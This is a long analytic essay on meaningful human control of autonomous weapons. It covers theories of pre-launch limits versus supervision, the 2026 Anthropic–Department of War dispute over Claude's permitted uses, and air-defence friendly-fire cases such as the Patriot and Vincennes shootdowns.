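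Devitt uses two archers to illustrate the role of skill. The expert feels the wind changing and shoots during a lull. The novice wants to hit the bullseye just as much, but shoots without considering the conditions or his own state, and so lacks meaningful control of the arrow. Neither can control the arrow after releasing it. Devitt concludes that meaningful human control requires operators to *know* that a system is reliable and suits its surroundings.

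Miracchi's definition improves on the formula because it separates different kinds of uncertainty. A commander may reasonably launch a missile without knowing which of five enemy tanks it will hit, but not without knowing whether it will hit a tank or an ambulance. A single failure rate can hide this difference, while a list of permissible uncertainties would make it explicit. The definition also covers uncertainty unrelated to malfunction, such as not knowing which particular vehicles or people an autonomous weapon will strike. Miracchi leaves open whether that ignorance is acceptable.

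Her definition leaves open how much uncertainty is too much. She expects people to disagree about this because their values differ, and she hopes that countries can work towards standards they all accept without having to adopt Western ones. That hope is reasonable, but two governments could both accept the definition and still set very different bounds. The choice of *t* in the formula raises the same problem. If a government tolerates one wrongful harm in 100 uses, the weapon that previously required people to prevent 99% of its failures requires no human control. The central argument therefore does little to restrain an army that sets its own limit.

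### Harm that goes to plan

Devitt herself, who now writes as Kate Conroy, raised a stronger objection to the argument at an international conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent in October 2024. In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Conroy (2024) said that "focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes." She argued that humans in the loop had meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI has enabled in current conflicts, and that the AI had a limited role and did exactly what they asked.

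The model does not account for harm of this kind. If a commander intends to destroy a block of flats and the weapon destroys it, the weapon has not failed, and a supervisor has nothing to correct. Greater reliability would increase the harm, since more of the commander's attacks would succeed. Conroy adds that whether a weapon is "predictable enough" is partly a subjective judgment, which people and organisations will make in light of their military aims. An army that cares little about civilians will accept much less predictability.

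The best reply is that the argument concerns only harm that the user did not intend, and states a necessary condition for preventing it. Roff and Moyes say that predictable, reliable and transparent technology cannot ensure human control by itself, because control also depends on which outcomes people seek and which they want to avoid. This is why they also list accountability. Predictability also helps indirectly with deliberate harm, because a commander who attacks civilians can't plausibly blame a malfunction if everyone understands how the weapon behaves, as they could if it were erratic.

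This reply answers only part of the objection. If most civilian deaths involving AI result from deliberate decisions, diplomats who focus on predictability are working on the smaller problem. Conroy makes this point cautiously, with the word "arguably", and gives no figures. The cases she describes also had humans in the loop, so they are weak evidence of what will happen when armies launch large numbers of weapons that choose their own targets. If such weapons become common before they become dependable, unintended harm should make up a growing share of the total.

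Conroy objects to treating predictability as the main thing that regulators should demand, but she does not dismiss reliability. She warned the same session that weapons built on machine learning can be very unreliable and that people should not believe the defence industry's marketing about their precision. She also said that engineers can make autonomous weapons highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and gave the example of a close-in weapon system, a type of gun that includes Phalanx.

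### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 the argument was central to a public dispute between the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude AI models. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the terms for the department had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that in the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance.

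Under American rules, a contract for "all lawful uses" could cover fully autonomous weapons that had passed the department's approval process. The department's directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this does not mean a human must be in the loop. Someone may assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and then let it operate by itself. The Research Service noted in April that the department was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside such weapons, and the dispute was about what it might do later.

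Anthropic based its refusal mainly on reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote on 26 February that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. According to the court's order, Anthropic also argued in Amodei's emails to the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake might be.

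Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons is very close to the central argument. He defined them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely, so nobody can catch a failure during the attack. In the model, *c* is then zero, except for what people can prevent by deciding where and when to launch, and the weapon itself has to be good enough to meet the limit. Amodei claimed that it is not. He supported the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, where people can still intervene, and left room to change his mind about full autonomy if reliability improved. He called for not using fully autonomous weapons, rather than for supervising them more, which is the right conclusion if people cannot control a thing well enough.

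But he gave no failure rate, and no tolerable rate to compare it with. He also spoke of leading AI systems in general, although reliability depends on the task, the user and the conditions. An AI model that chooses among radars in an empty desert has fewer chances to cause wrongful harm than one that chooses among people in a city. His general claim is easier to defend because the department was asking for permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and a supplier who does not know where the customer will use a product has to consider the hardest conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability lagged well behind accuracy in recent AI agents, although none of their tasks involved weapons.

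Anthropic had commercial reasons not to call its own product unreliable. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reported that, according to company executives, the government's response could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation. That risk lends its claim some credibility, though Anthropic also says that safety is central to its purpose and may have wanted to be seen acting on it. Neither side knew everything relevant, since Anthropic knew how its models tend to fail while the department knew the missions.

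Anthropic also had grounds other than reliability. Amodei's statement adds that without proper oversight, autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops, and that they need guardrails which do not yet exist. In an essay in January he had called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent totalitarian uses of AI. Better engineering could eventually remove the reliability objection, but not the worry about totalitarian uses, because a government that wanted to turn an army of autonomous weapons on its own citizens would find the weapons more useful if they always worked. Amodei's objection to mass domestic surveillance depends still more on values, since he calls it incompatible with democracy.

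According to the order, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. The department did not claim in its answer that Claude was reliable enough. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the department's new contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that his department would designate the company a "supply chain risk".

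The department also argued from unpredictability to justify the designation. In a memorandum, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable or alter it mid-operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. There was little evidence for these claims. The U.S. District Court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running on the department's systems, and found that a deployed model does not change by itself. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect.

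The remaining worry was about the supplier. The Justice Department argued that Anthropic's restrictions could leave the military uncertain about how it could use Claude and could disable systems during operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, likewise pointed to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical technology keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had expected the department to phone it in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. An army has good reason not to depend on a phone call to a private company during a battle. But the danger here is that a system will be unavailable when soldiers need it, while Anthropic was concerned that a system would attack the wrong people. More reliable software would help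 only with Anthropic's worry. The department also had a simpler remedy, since Amodei had offered several times to help it switch suppliers.

The courts have divided over the government's treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for its criticism, though she noted that the Department of War may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting in a separate case under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court reasoned that balancing the risks of new technology is part of the Secretary's responsibility. Both cases concerned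 the government's power to exclude a supplier, not whether Claude could safely run a weapon. But the appeals court's reasoning bears on who decides how much risk is tolerable, a question the central argument leaves open. Anthropic thought the maker of a product could refuse to supply it for uses the maker considered too dangerous, while the department thought this decision belonged to the military alone.

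## Can limits set before launch replace supervision during an attack?

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because nobody could step in when one made a mistake. But people can also prevent mistakes before an attack, by deciding where a weapon will operate, how long it will stay active and what it may strike. Wood argues that these decisions can be enough for meaningful human control, even over an off-the-loop weapon, which nobody can guide or stop after launch.

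Armed forces already rely on control exercised before launch. Soldiers lay anti-tank mines, fire artillery over long distances and launch missiles that find their own way to the target, and few people think these acts are wrong in themselves. Wood infers that people do not have to exercise control during the attack. He cares instead about whether the use of force follows from human choices and whether people can foresee how different choices would change it.

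### Narrowing what a weapon can do

The simplest limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. A weapon without a visible-light camera cannot pick out people by race. These limits hold however badly the targeting software performs. A timer that switches the weapon off an hour after launch is nearly as dependable, though it can break.

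Users can then set operational constraints, such as the place and time of the attack, to keep the weapon away from people and objects it might wrongly strike. Finally, they set targeting parameters, which define what counts as a target. They can require several sensors to agree, raise the confidence the software must reach before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings that identify what the weapon must never strike.

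None of this amounts to control unless the user is competent. He must know the weapon well enough to foresee the range of possible results and to choose limits that narrow it, but he need not foresee which result will occur. In Wood's example, a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and sends a weapon that can do it. He may not know how many vehicles are there or where they are parked, but each one the weapon hits is one he meant to destroy.

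Wood borrows a distinction from a 2016 article by Sean Welsh between the "policy loop", where people define an autonomous weapon's rules, and the "firing loop", where the weapon mechanically follows them. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people to be in the policy loop but not necessarily in the firing loop.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to human reasons, and they think autonomous weapons are likely to fail this requirement. Wood replies that international law has never required weapons to respond to reasons. A grenade doesn't, so the soldier has to consider the reasons before he throws it. This is a good reply as long as the soldier knows the relevant reasons in advance. If an ambulance arrives after launch, the user has a new reason to hold fire, but he can no longer act on it and the weapon cannot recognise it. A person in the firing loop might notice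 the ambulance and stop the attack.

Wood does not claim that every weapon under control in his sense is acceptable to use. He assumes that armies act in good faith, and says his argument is not necessarily a case for deploying such weapons.

### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds its targets with radar, microphones and seismic sensors. It reliably distinguishes tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A responsible user would keep it away from building sites and farmland. The user could instead launch it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be using their machines but enemy tanks may still be deployed.

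An example with invented figures shows how much these limits might achieve. Suppose four bulldozers work in the search area by day and the weapon would attack half of them, causing two wrongful strikes per launch. If the weapon is launched only at night, when one bulldozer is there on one night in ten, the average falls to 0.05, or one wrongful strike in 20 launches. Adding a sensor that rejects nine-tenths of the bulldozers the weapon would otherwise attack reduces this to one in 200. Together, these measures cut wrongful strikes 400-fold without anyone watching the attack, but the rate is still 50 times the maximum of one in 10,000 used in the earlier model. To meet that maximum, even with the sensor, the user would have to find a place where a bulldozer is out on only one night in 500.

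Wood says that combining several kinds of sensor makes a weapon more reliable, which is true if the sensors make different mistakes. Suppose each of three sensors mistakes 30% of bulldozers for tanks. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about only 2.7% of bulldozers, but if they all mistake the same bulldozers for tanks, the figure will still be 30%. Shared errors are a real danger here, because a bulldozer is similar to a tank in size, noise and weight. A camera would help more, since the two have different shapes. However, an ordinary camera works worst in the dark, so a user who launches at night to avoid farmers may lose most of its benefit.

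Requiring all three sensors to agree also makes the weapon miss more tanks. If each sensor recognises 90% of tanks, and their errors are again independent, all three will agree on only 73%. Wood notes that tanks on soft ground may cause little or no vibration, so a user there might sensibly switch off the seismic sensor. The weapon would then find more tanks but have one fewer check against hitting a bulldozer.

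Wood accepts that some risk remains whatever the user does. He compares the user to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that civilians may be inside. If civilians die, the soldier still controlled his grenade. Similarly, a user who knew that his weapon might hit a bulldozer was still in control of it when it hit one.

This shows that the user is responsible for the strike, but not that the risk was acceptable. A commander who knowingly launched the same weapon beside a busy building site would be in control of it but using it wrongly, like someone who fires a gun blindly into the air. Meaningful control in Wood's sense is therefore a fairly weak condition, and civilians' safety depends mostly on how good the chosen limits are. The grenade comparison also leaves out the age of the user's information. The soldier with the grenade acts on what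 he saw seconds ago, while the user of an anti-tank weapon may be relying on a survey from that morning.

Wood cites Brimstone, a British missile, as an example of a weapon that finds tanks by radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that the original version, which selected its own targets, was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the Afghanistan campaign. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a modified missile that let a person choose the target with a laser. Limits set before launch were evidently not enough for that war. This is consistent with Wood's argument, which implies that such a weapon is unsuitable in some places, but it also suggests that the weapon may be unsuitable for many of the wars that armies fight.

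### Extending a will and handing it over

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if a person decides what to do and uses the machine to do it, and "will-offloading" if the person lets the machine's output replace their own judgement. A weapon that operates without human supervision ("off the loop") can extend its user's will. But decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and may recommend targets, can lead people to offload their will even though a human makes every final decision to strike.

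The order of events is central to Wood's argument. The user of an autonomous weapon has to think about the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses before launching it, because there will be no later chance. With decision-support software, the machine's recommendation comes first and influences everything the analyst thinks afterwards. Analysts may also come to believe that the software is a better judge than they are because it has taken in far more information, and Wood says that people who simply defer to it become cogs in a machine.

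Wood considers the objection that a senior officer who sets up targeting software, and tells analysts to act on its recommendations, is doing the same thing as someone who sets the limits of an autonomous weapon. He replies that the cases differ in kind because the analysts become involved only after the software has made its recommendation. That is true of the analysts, but it does not distinguish the senior officer from the weapon's user, since both set rules in advance and leave a machine to apply them. The analysts can also reject a recommendation, whereas nobody can reject a target chosen by an off-the-loop weapon.

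The better conclusion is that whether people hand over their judgement to a machine depends on how they use it. Wood partly accepts this when he says that design and training affect whether they do. A commander could also hand over his judgement before launching an autonomous weapon. If he takes the search area, the time and the forecast of civilian movements from software without checking them, he has given up the decisions that were supposed to keep him in control.

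### Adding supervision to the limits

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report that the ICRC produced with SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, want supervision as well as limits in most circumstances. They identify three kinds of control:

- **Control over the weapon** restricts its targets, area, duration and effects, and includes mechanisms that shut it down if something goes wrong.
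- **Control over the environment** keeps civilians and the weapon apart. An army can use the weapon only where there are no civilians, or set up exclusion zones, barriers and warnings to keep them out.
- **Control through human–machine interaction** lets people supervise the weapon and intervene.

The first two are much like Wood's limits, though he puts more weight on choosing a suitable place than on making one suitable. The main disagreement is over the third. Boulanin and colleagues point out that some of the assumptions a user makes when planning an attack may become false between launch and impact. Someone then has to notice and stop the attack. They conclude that supervision seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

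They accept that supervision might be unnecessary for a weapon that attacks only objects, in some narrow circumstances where limits on the weapon and its surroundings make the user sufficiently certain that civilians are not at risk. An anti-tank weapon sent into an empty desert for a few minutes might qualify. So the two sides disagree more about how common such cases are than about whether they exist.

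Nobody can supervise a mine, so armies relied on fences, warning signs and landmarks to protect people. Boulanin and colleagues say that these measures were ineffective at reducing the risk to civilians, and a treaty banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. But Wood wants narrow limits on time as well as place, whereas a mine may stay active for years. The failure of minefields is therefore strong evidence against unsupervised weapons without a time limit, but much weaker evidence against a weapon that switches itself off after an hour.

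Boulanin and colleagues also claim that all existing autonomous weapons operate under direct human supervision. This contradicts their treatment of landmines as crude autonomous weapons. The claim fits air-defence systems and most loitering munitions (weapons that circle over an area in search of a target) much better.

Supervision is also expensive. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people a team of robots needs:

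N(humans) = N(vehicles) + N(payloads) + 1

Ten drones that each carry one payload, such as a weapon, would need 21 people: one for each drone, one for each payload, and a safety officer. An army that had that many people available would have little reason to make the drones autonomous to save staff, though it might still want the speed that autonomy provides. People are also poor at watching machines for long periods, so even 21 supervisors could miss a mistake.

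### Different weapons, different levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini think no single level of supervision suits every weapon. They adapt a scale from Noel Sharkey, who ranked the ways people and machines can share the work of choosing and attacking targets. Their default rule permits only the two levels with the most human control, unless states agree on an exception.

| Level | Who chooses the target | Where Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow it |
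|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person chooses the target and starts the attack | Any weapon |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them | Any weapon |
| 3 | Software chooses a target and a person must approve it | By agreement, for targets that people picked during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| 4 | Software chooses and attacks while a person watches and can veto | By agreement, for weapons that only defend against objects, such as incoming missiles |
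| 5 | Software chooses and attacks, following goals that people set in advance | Nowhere, unless limits on place and time are so tight that the choice of target is still traceable to a person |

The exceptions would depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Swarming, learning and long searches make a weapon less predictable, so Amoroso and Tamburrini count them as reasons to stay at the first two levels.

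Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme and Wood's argument lead to different conclusions about D-14. Suppose an operator sees a line of tanks and fires several missiles at it, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. Amoroso and Tamburrini place this at level 1 because a person chose that line of tanks. If the operator instead marks out a box on a map and lets a missile search it for tanks, they think the missile has in effect chosen the target. They call this a borderline case but would not make it an exception. Wood's soldier has marked out the same kind of box, and Wood considers him in control.

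Amoroso and Tamburrini are right that the two operators differ, since someone who has seen the tanks probably also knows what is standing next to them. The difference is in how detailed and recent the operator's knowledge is, so an attack on a marked box that a drone filmed five minutes ago may be safer than one on a line of tanks glimpsed through smoke. The levels do not measure this knowledge directly. They also rank a hurried approval at level 3 above a carefully planned attack at level 5, although Boulanin and colleagues warn that if people rubber-stamp a machine's choices, the weapon is an autonomous one "masquerading" as remote-controlled. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by demanding that operators be trained and that the software be able to explain its choices.

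Their default rule has the advantage of not depending on the good faith that Wood assumes. A commander could not use a level 5 weapon simply by declaring his limits good enough, because states would first have to agree on the exception.

Control can also improve from one attack to the next. Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar whom Wood cites, describes controlling autonomous weapons as a cyclical process. Boulanin and colleagues include a stage after each use in which an army assesses the weapon's effects and learns from them. If a weapon strikes a bulldozer on a night when nobody expected one, its users can tighten the limits before the next launch, which helps civilians in the next search area but comes too late for the bulldozer's driver.

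### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes replacing the idea of control with that of command. It takes "control" to mean that a person directly oversees a machine and can intervene, and argues that this wastes the advantages of autonomy because it slows a weapon to human speed and relies on a communication link that an enemy can disrupt. The proposal draws on mission command, a military philosophy with origins in the Prussian army, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a mission and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. A machine would likewise act by itself within its commander's intent.

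This resembles Wood's view, since in both cases people set limits and then leave the weapon to operate within them unsupervised. But Wood insists that a weapon executes a process and decides nothing, while *Meaningful Human Command* treats machines as members of a team that can show "disciplined initiative". Mission command works among people because a good subordinate understands the reason for an order and can tell when following it would defeat its purpose. A weapon under this kind of command would have a subordinate's freedom without the understanding that makes that freedom safe. The proposal's own review of mission command's principles lists mutual trust as inapplicable to machines, and shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative as only partly applicable. It also concedes that machines are more likely to misinterpret their instructions in complex environments.

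Devitt published an earlier, more cautious version of the idea in 2023. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt modelled it on the directives patients write about their future medical care. People would specify in advance which well-bounded actions a system may take in a range of scenarios. This is close to Welsh's policy loop and has the same weakness, because nobody can write a directive for a situation they have not thought of.

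### When the forecast goes out of date

Limits set before launch work as long as the surroundings match the user's forecast, which is less likely on long missions. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that the Harpy NG, a version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can search for up to nine hours. Suppose civilians enter the search area at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that none has entered after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/10), which is 95% after half an hour but only 41% after nine hours. If the area is four times as large and civilians enter it four times as often, the chance after nine hours falls to about 3%. Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon, because everything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. The user's forecast therefore has to hold for the full nine hours.

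A narrow target profile makes these surprises less dangerous. If a weapon attacks only tanks, its user needs to forecast the movements of heavy machines but not of people on foot. Boulanin and colleagues think that a user may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching a profile is a lawful target, if the profile covers only things that are military by nature, such as warships or incoming missiles. The assumption is much less safe for a bridge or a house, which may stop being a lawful target when enemy soldiers leave it.

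A sensible limit can also become dangerous when civilians change their movements. Suppose the army launches its anti-tank weapon only at night, because farmers are normally at home then. If the fighting comes closer, the farmers may flee with their families on tractors after dark, while the weapon is searching. A supervisor with a video feed might recognise a column of refugees, but the weapon would detect only large, loud and heavy machines.

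Enemies also move, and may do so because of the limits. If they learn that the weapon searches for targets only at night and away from farmland, they can drive their tanks through farmland by day. The commander must then let them pass, use another weapon or loosen the limits that made this one acceptable. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a similar case, in which an enemy moves a mobile radar next to a school or hospital while a Harpy is searching for it.

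Supervision would help in these cases only if the supervisor's link to the weapon worked. Boulanin and colleagues say that planners should expect an enemy to jam the link, so they should rely more on limits and fail-safe mechanisms. Losing the link does little harm if the limits are adequate on their own. Otherwise, the weapon should stop attacking when the link fails, like the drone in Devitt's example, even though this lets an enemy defeat it with a jammer. An army under pressure will be tempted to let the weapon keep attacking. If it does, a weapon it approved for supervised use will be operating without supervision, under limits that nobody thought sufficient on their own.

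Learning after launch causes a different problem, because the weapon changes as well as its surroundings. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field from his argument and suggests that armies should not deploy them at all. His argument needs this exclusion because a weapon that revises what it counts as a tank is no longer following the rule its user set, and the user cannot foresee the effects of a rule he has never seen. Physical limits would still hold, since a weapon with a range of five miles cannot learn to fly fifty. Armies could still retrain a weapon between missions, but they would have to test it again and reconsider every limit that depended on how the old version behaved.

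## Can people supervise a weapon they cannot predict?

The case for supervising a weapon depends on people catching a large share of its failures. The model of wrongful harm did not specify that share. Much of the best evidence on it comes from air defence, where crews have supervised highly automated weapons for decades and official inquiries have examined some of the worst failures.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

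The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its software classifies each object on its radar, for example as an aircraft or one of several kinds of missile, and shows it to the crew as a symbol. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles heading for their radars.

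In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, a Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Barry Main and David Rhys Williams.

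The crew had followed their rules of engagement. US Central Command reached the same conclusion in its own investigation, finding that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Much had gone wrong before the symbol appeared. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, which may not have shown in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the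 United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and knew little about what else was in the air.

The crew's training made them less likely to question the symbol. The US Army taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had drilled this crew in recognising generic threats, not in spotting false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

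On 2 April Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to an aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre acted on reports from both batteries, and the published summary of the investigation did not explain why the batteries were wrong. Three groups of people could have caught the mistake, but their agreement was weak evidence that the jet was a missile, because the command centre depended on the batteries and both batteries used the same type of system. Human checks that share a source can fail together, as sensors can.

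### One error in 20,000, or one in six

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, nevertheless judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

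Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights mean the risk to a friendly pilot was only about one in 20,000 per flight. But the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put the same two incidents at 18% of the Patriot's engagements, so more than one in six times that a crew fired, it was firing at a friendly aircraft. The laboratory called that rate unacceptable.

The gap between the two figures arises because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If the software recognises every enemy missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, then with 4,000 friendly flights for each missile it raises four false alarms for every true one. A crew that believes every alarm will be wrong 80% of the time. If missiles and friendly flights were equally common, 99.9% of the same software's alarms would be correct. The Board similarly criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation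 and its crews' trust in the software, saying that they suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to the war the crews were fighting.

The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also called for better information sharing between air defence units, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and repairs to the identification system, which had performed poorly in many training exercises. The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's transponder could fail and closer co-ordination between airspace planners and users. The head of RAF Strike Command added that every aircraft's transponder should be checked after take-off and that pilots should get a cockpit warning of every kind of transponder failure. Most of these measures make friendly aircraft easier to identify,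 so they would help whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

The failures were more predictable to the Army than to the crews. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of air defence systems, reports that the Army already knew the Patriot's classification was not completely reliable. It did not tell operators, and repeatedly claimed that a technical fix was on its way. The Army had also become so confident in the automatic mode that it cut back training and staffed the system with less experienced crews. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire on the Tornado. In a briefing quoted in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the Army admitted that, after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied".

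### Mechanical failure, misclassification and human error

The software misclassified the Tornado, and the crew accepted the classification. On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, instead misread correct information from the ship's system and shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The decision to fire came only four minutes after the airliner first appeared on the radar.

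The Vincennes was skirmishing with Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and told the captain it was descending, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Bode and Watts trace this partly to the way Aegis displayed information. The system had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. The Pentagon's investigators found that Aegis had performed as designed, since it could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. They also thought the stress of combat had probably contributed to the mistake.

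The Vincennes disaster shows that people can add harm by intervening. There was no machine failure to correct, and a human decision caused the disaster. But "human error" is an incomplete description if the display made the error easy to make, and Bode and Watts argue that the phrase often protects the technology from scrutiny.

Better judgement about targets would not help with a mechanical failure. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise, which the South African authorities blamed on a mechanical fault. People need maintenance, physical barriers and a way to cut the power to deal with such faults, whereas misclassification requires someone who can doubt the software and check it against other information, and a misread display requires a better one. The Tornado accident combined mechanical failure, misclassification and human omissions,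 so an operator could have handled one of these very well and still lost the aircraft.

### What operators of air defence systems do

Bode and Watts examined whether the problems with the Patriot and Aegis were typical. They catalogued 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states have operated, chosen to cover short-range guns and missiles, longer-range area defences and defences against ballistic missiles. They used manufacturers' material, government publications, think-tank reports and the press to describe which tasks each system had automated and how this had changed over time. They also studied in detail four systems that had shot down civilian airliners or friendly military aircraft.

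They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, which left them with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator has little to do most of the time, but must understand a complicated situation almost instantly when something goes wrong. In automatic mode, several of the short-range systems reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it.

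Bode and Watts discuss the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian missile crew shot down over Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles and mistook the airliner for one. The operator tried to get authorisation from his superiors but could not reach them, and he had about ten seconds to interpret what he saw. Bode and Watts think the weapon was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile for the software to have confused them. If so, control failed even with a person fully in the loop, because he had very little time or information.

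Bode and Watts conclude that operators can exercise meaningful control only if they understand how the system chooses targets and where its weaknesses lie, know enough about the situation around them, and can scrutinise the machine's choices instead of over-trusting it. The operators who fired on the Tornado had a full minute to decide, but they met none of these conditions.

The study is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. It describes its catalogue as indicative, since many capabilities are secret, manufacturers may exaggerate, and rules of engagement are rarely public. Its case studies were also chosen because something had gone wrong. When an operator correctly ignores a false alarm, there is no accident to investigate. A reporter who accompanied Patriot units in 2003 described screens showing missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled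 as missiles. Patriots shot down only two friendly aircraft, so crews or later software corrections must have dealt with most of these errors. Without knowing how many false alarms there were, nobody can calculate the share of failures that people caught.

### Predicting a machine and predicting a person

In an experiment, researchers can count both the failures people recognise and those they miss. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, asked 119 students in Zurich to predict whether a spaceship in a computer game would land safely. Each student first played 30 rounds to learn how the game worked. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by an AI and 20 by a human. Each recording stopped between half and three-quarters of the way through, and the students guessed how the landing would end. They could earn money for correct guesses.

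The researchers selected the recordings so that the AI and the human each succeeded in 60% of landings. Any difference in the guesses therefore reflected the players' predictability rather than their skill. Only some of the students knew whether the AI or the human was flying.

| Landings that students predicted correctly | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, when told who was flying | 61.6% | 69.8% |
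| Failures, when told who was flying | 54.2% | 65.9% |
| Successes, when not told | 58.6% | 65.6% |
| Failures, when not told | 57.5% | 66.2% |

Students were about nine percentage points worse at predicting the AI than at predicting human pilots. Telling them who was flying made no significant difference, so Kandul and colleagues attribute the gap to how the AI flew. People usually steadied the ship above the landing pad and then came down, while the AI tended to land outside the pad and slide into position.

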